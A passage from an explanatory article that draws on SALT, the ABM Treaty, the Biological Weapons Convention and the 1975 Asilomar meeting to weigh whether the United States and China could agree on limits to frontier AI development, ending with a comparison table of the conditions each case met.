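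The limit on defences helped make the limit on missiles possible. If one country could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike, it might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Once both gave up that kind of defence, they saved money, and each could stop adding launchers without losing its ability to retaliate.

Both sides checked compliance by satellite ("national technical means" in the treaty texts). They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellite checks worked for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied a breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

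A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added more. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles, so 550 permitted launchers carried 1,650 warheads. Some Soviet missiles later carried ten each.

This undermined much of the freeze's purpose. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 200 and would have 800 left. A surprise attack looks much more attractive in the second case, even though both countries have kept to the limit on launchers.

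The negotiators knew about multiple warheads but could not agree on a ban. The United States, which was ahead, proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed banning production but allowing testing, which would have let it catch up. The American lead lasted about five years. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the negotiation, said he wished he had thought through what a world of multiple warheads would mean.

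The two governments largely kept to the launcher limits after the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. They signed SALT II in 1979, which did restrict missiles with multiple warheads, but the United States never ratified it. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller states. ControlAI credits SALT with preparing the way for the later treaties that reduced arsenals. Senator Bernie Sanders prefers one of those later treaties as a model for AI, the 1980s agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. That treaty, signed in 1987, abolished a class of missiles and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases, but it came 15 years after the first SALT agreements, which relied on satellites alone for verification.

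### Could there be a SALT for self-improving AI?

Amodei's September essay sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he models on SALT, according to The New Indian Express. The comparison is useful because SALT was an agreement between enemies that limited a weapon without abolishing it, and it didn't require either side to believe in the other's good intentions.

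Sinha objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites count missiles. Amodei concedes that labs might find ways around limits on what goes into AI research. People inside the industry also disagree about what to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers pacing to a pause.

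Sinha is right about satellites, but an agreement could rely on people inside the labs. In a television interview in September, Amodei suggested that evaluators could help set a speed limit by telling labs what pace they can keep up with (龙, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report on the interview). Such a limit would count new models, which is simpler than measuring intelligence. If evaluators needed 60 days to study each new model before a lab could use it in research, the lab could start using at most six a year.

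Labs would then have a reason to fit more improvement into each model, much as the superpowers fitted more warheads onto each missile. The agreement would also have to limit how much each model could improve on the last, which would again raise the problem of measuring improvement. China would have to admit evaluators whom the United States trusts, and the United States would have to admit evaluators whom China trusts. Soviet leaders did not accept comparable inspections until the 1980s.

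Another option is to limit only what outsiders can see. Sinha describes the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The United States and the Soviet Union obeyed the ban and moved their tests underground, so the air became cleaner but weapons development continued. Similarly, a limit on very large new data centres might slow the growth of compute but lead labs to put more effort into getting better results from the chips they have.

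Harris thinks an AI treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. SALT offers a way around this. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to two, but the Interim Agreement was not a treaty under American law, so it needed only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. When it approved the agreement, Congress also demanded that any future treaty set weapons limits for the United States no lower than the Soviet Union's. An American president who offered China a path to equality would probably face similar resistance.

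### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its generals found biological weapons slow and unpredictable. Poor countries could also afford to copy them, so a global ban suited a rich country like the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile use, though they may study them for medicine and defence.

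The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three original sponsors, set up Biopreparat within about two years of signing, which made weapons under the cover of a civilian drugs industry. The full programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

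In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme went on for another decade. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

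Suspicion helped keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. This was a stag hunt with no means of reassurance. The United States had stopped, but officials in Moscow had no good way to confirm it, and some had careers that depended on not believing it.

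More than 180 countries now belong to the convention, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. This has some value, because a secret programme is harder to run and cannot be used to threaten anyone openly. Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI labs raise a similar objection, that outsiders might learn how their models work. *Governing dual-use technologies*, which draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, lists reliable verification and how to respond to cheating among subjects that still need research.

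The convention is the closest of the five cases to a ban on superintelligence, such as the one proposed in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. That article argues that international security assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons, and that superintelligence would overturn this assumption. Contagious germs are a partial exception to it, since they can spread back to the army that released them. This is one reason the United States could give up biological weapons so easily. If governments came to see superintelligence in the same way, self-interest would provide some of the restraint that a treaty is meant to secure. But Soviet leaders knew of the same risk from germs and still built the weapons.

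The site of a violation would be harder to hide with AI than with biological weapons, because training a frontier model still takes a very large data centre. A laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in an ordinary-looking building, using equipment that also makes vaccines. But outsiders would find it as hard to judge what is happening inside a data centre as to judge the purpose of a fermentation tank.

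### The Asilomar meeting, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a method called *recombinant DNA*. Some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

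About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these principles into rules. Local committees reviewed each project, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose funding.

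The arrangement let scientists continue their work without a new law and gave the public precautions that it would not otherwise have had. The accidents people feared did not happen, and the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

Commercial competition tested the rules soon after the meeting. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, started in 1976 and joined a race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and then destroyed the results. A Harvard team flew to a high-security laboratory in England to do work the rules prevented it from doing at home. Genentech built its gene from chemicals instead of copying human DNA, which put it outside the strictest rules, and it won the race in 1978. The rules survived, but they favoured the company that found a legal way to avoid the strictest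 of them.

Homeland Security News Wire cites Asilomar as a case in which scientists kept research from advancing faster than their understanding of its risks, but argues that AI is different because "commercial rivals rarely hold back". The insulin race supports that claim, although nearly all the competitors stayed within the rules even when they strained them. The NIH could enforce the rules because it controlled the funding, and no single funder has that power over the frontier AI labs.

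AI researchers have tried to borrow Asilomar's prestige. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same site and published a set of principles. Like Berg's letter, the open letter that lab employees signed in July 2026 was a warning from people who do the work. But Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments first, while the lab employees asked governments for help and committed nobody to stopping.

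### Which conditions hold for AI?

An agreement is usually easier when the objects it limits can be counted, there are few parties, the parties are roughly equal, and compliance can be checked. It is harder when the technology has high military or commercial value, because each side gives up more. The last column shows how each condition applies to AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Baruch Plan | Naval treaty | SALT and ABM | Biological weapons | Asilomar | AI in late 2026 |
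|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Mines and plants, yes; hidden bombs, no | Yes | Launchers, yes; warheads, no | No | No | **Disputed**: chips, yes; self-improvement, no |
| Few parties | Two that mattered | Five | Two | Many | A few dozen laboratories | **Holds** for now |
| Rough parity | No, an American monopoly | Between two; Japan at 60 per cent | Yes, in different weapons | Not needed, in the American view | Yes, among leading laboratories | **Disputed** |
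| High military value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Not yet | **Holds** |
| High commercial value | Hoped for | Only to shipbuilders | Only to arms makers | Yes, but the ban left medicine alone | Not yet | **Holds** |
| Means of checking | Proposed, never built | Visible shipyards, shared data | Satellites | None | Funders and colleagues | **Disputed**: large sites, yes; their use, no |

AI is easier to restrain than biological weapons in one respect, because only two governments and fewer than a dozen developers matter at the frontier today. That could change if chips became plentiful or developers published the weights of very strong models.

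People disagree about whether the United States and China are at parity in AI because they measure different things. A seven-month gap between models looks like rough equality, but a ten-fold or sixteen-fold gap in compute does not. In 1972, the Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads and bombers, so they could treat their forces as balanced overall. The United States now leads in models and chips. China generates more electricity and leads in putting AI into machines, but neither advantage offsets the American lead as directly as warheads and bombers offset launchers.

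The dispute over verification is partly about how soon the tools could be ready. SALT suggests that governments can start before the tools are complete by limiting what they can already monitor, as long as they expect competition to move to areas the agreement doesn't cover and plan a second agreement for those areas.

AI differs most from all five cases in its commercial value. The naval treaty took orders away from shipbuilders, and three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to oppose further limits at the 1927 naval talks in Geneva. The talks failed mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers, but frontier labs now have far more at stake than the shipbuilders did.
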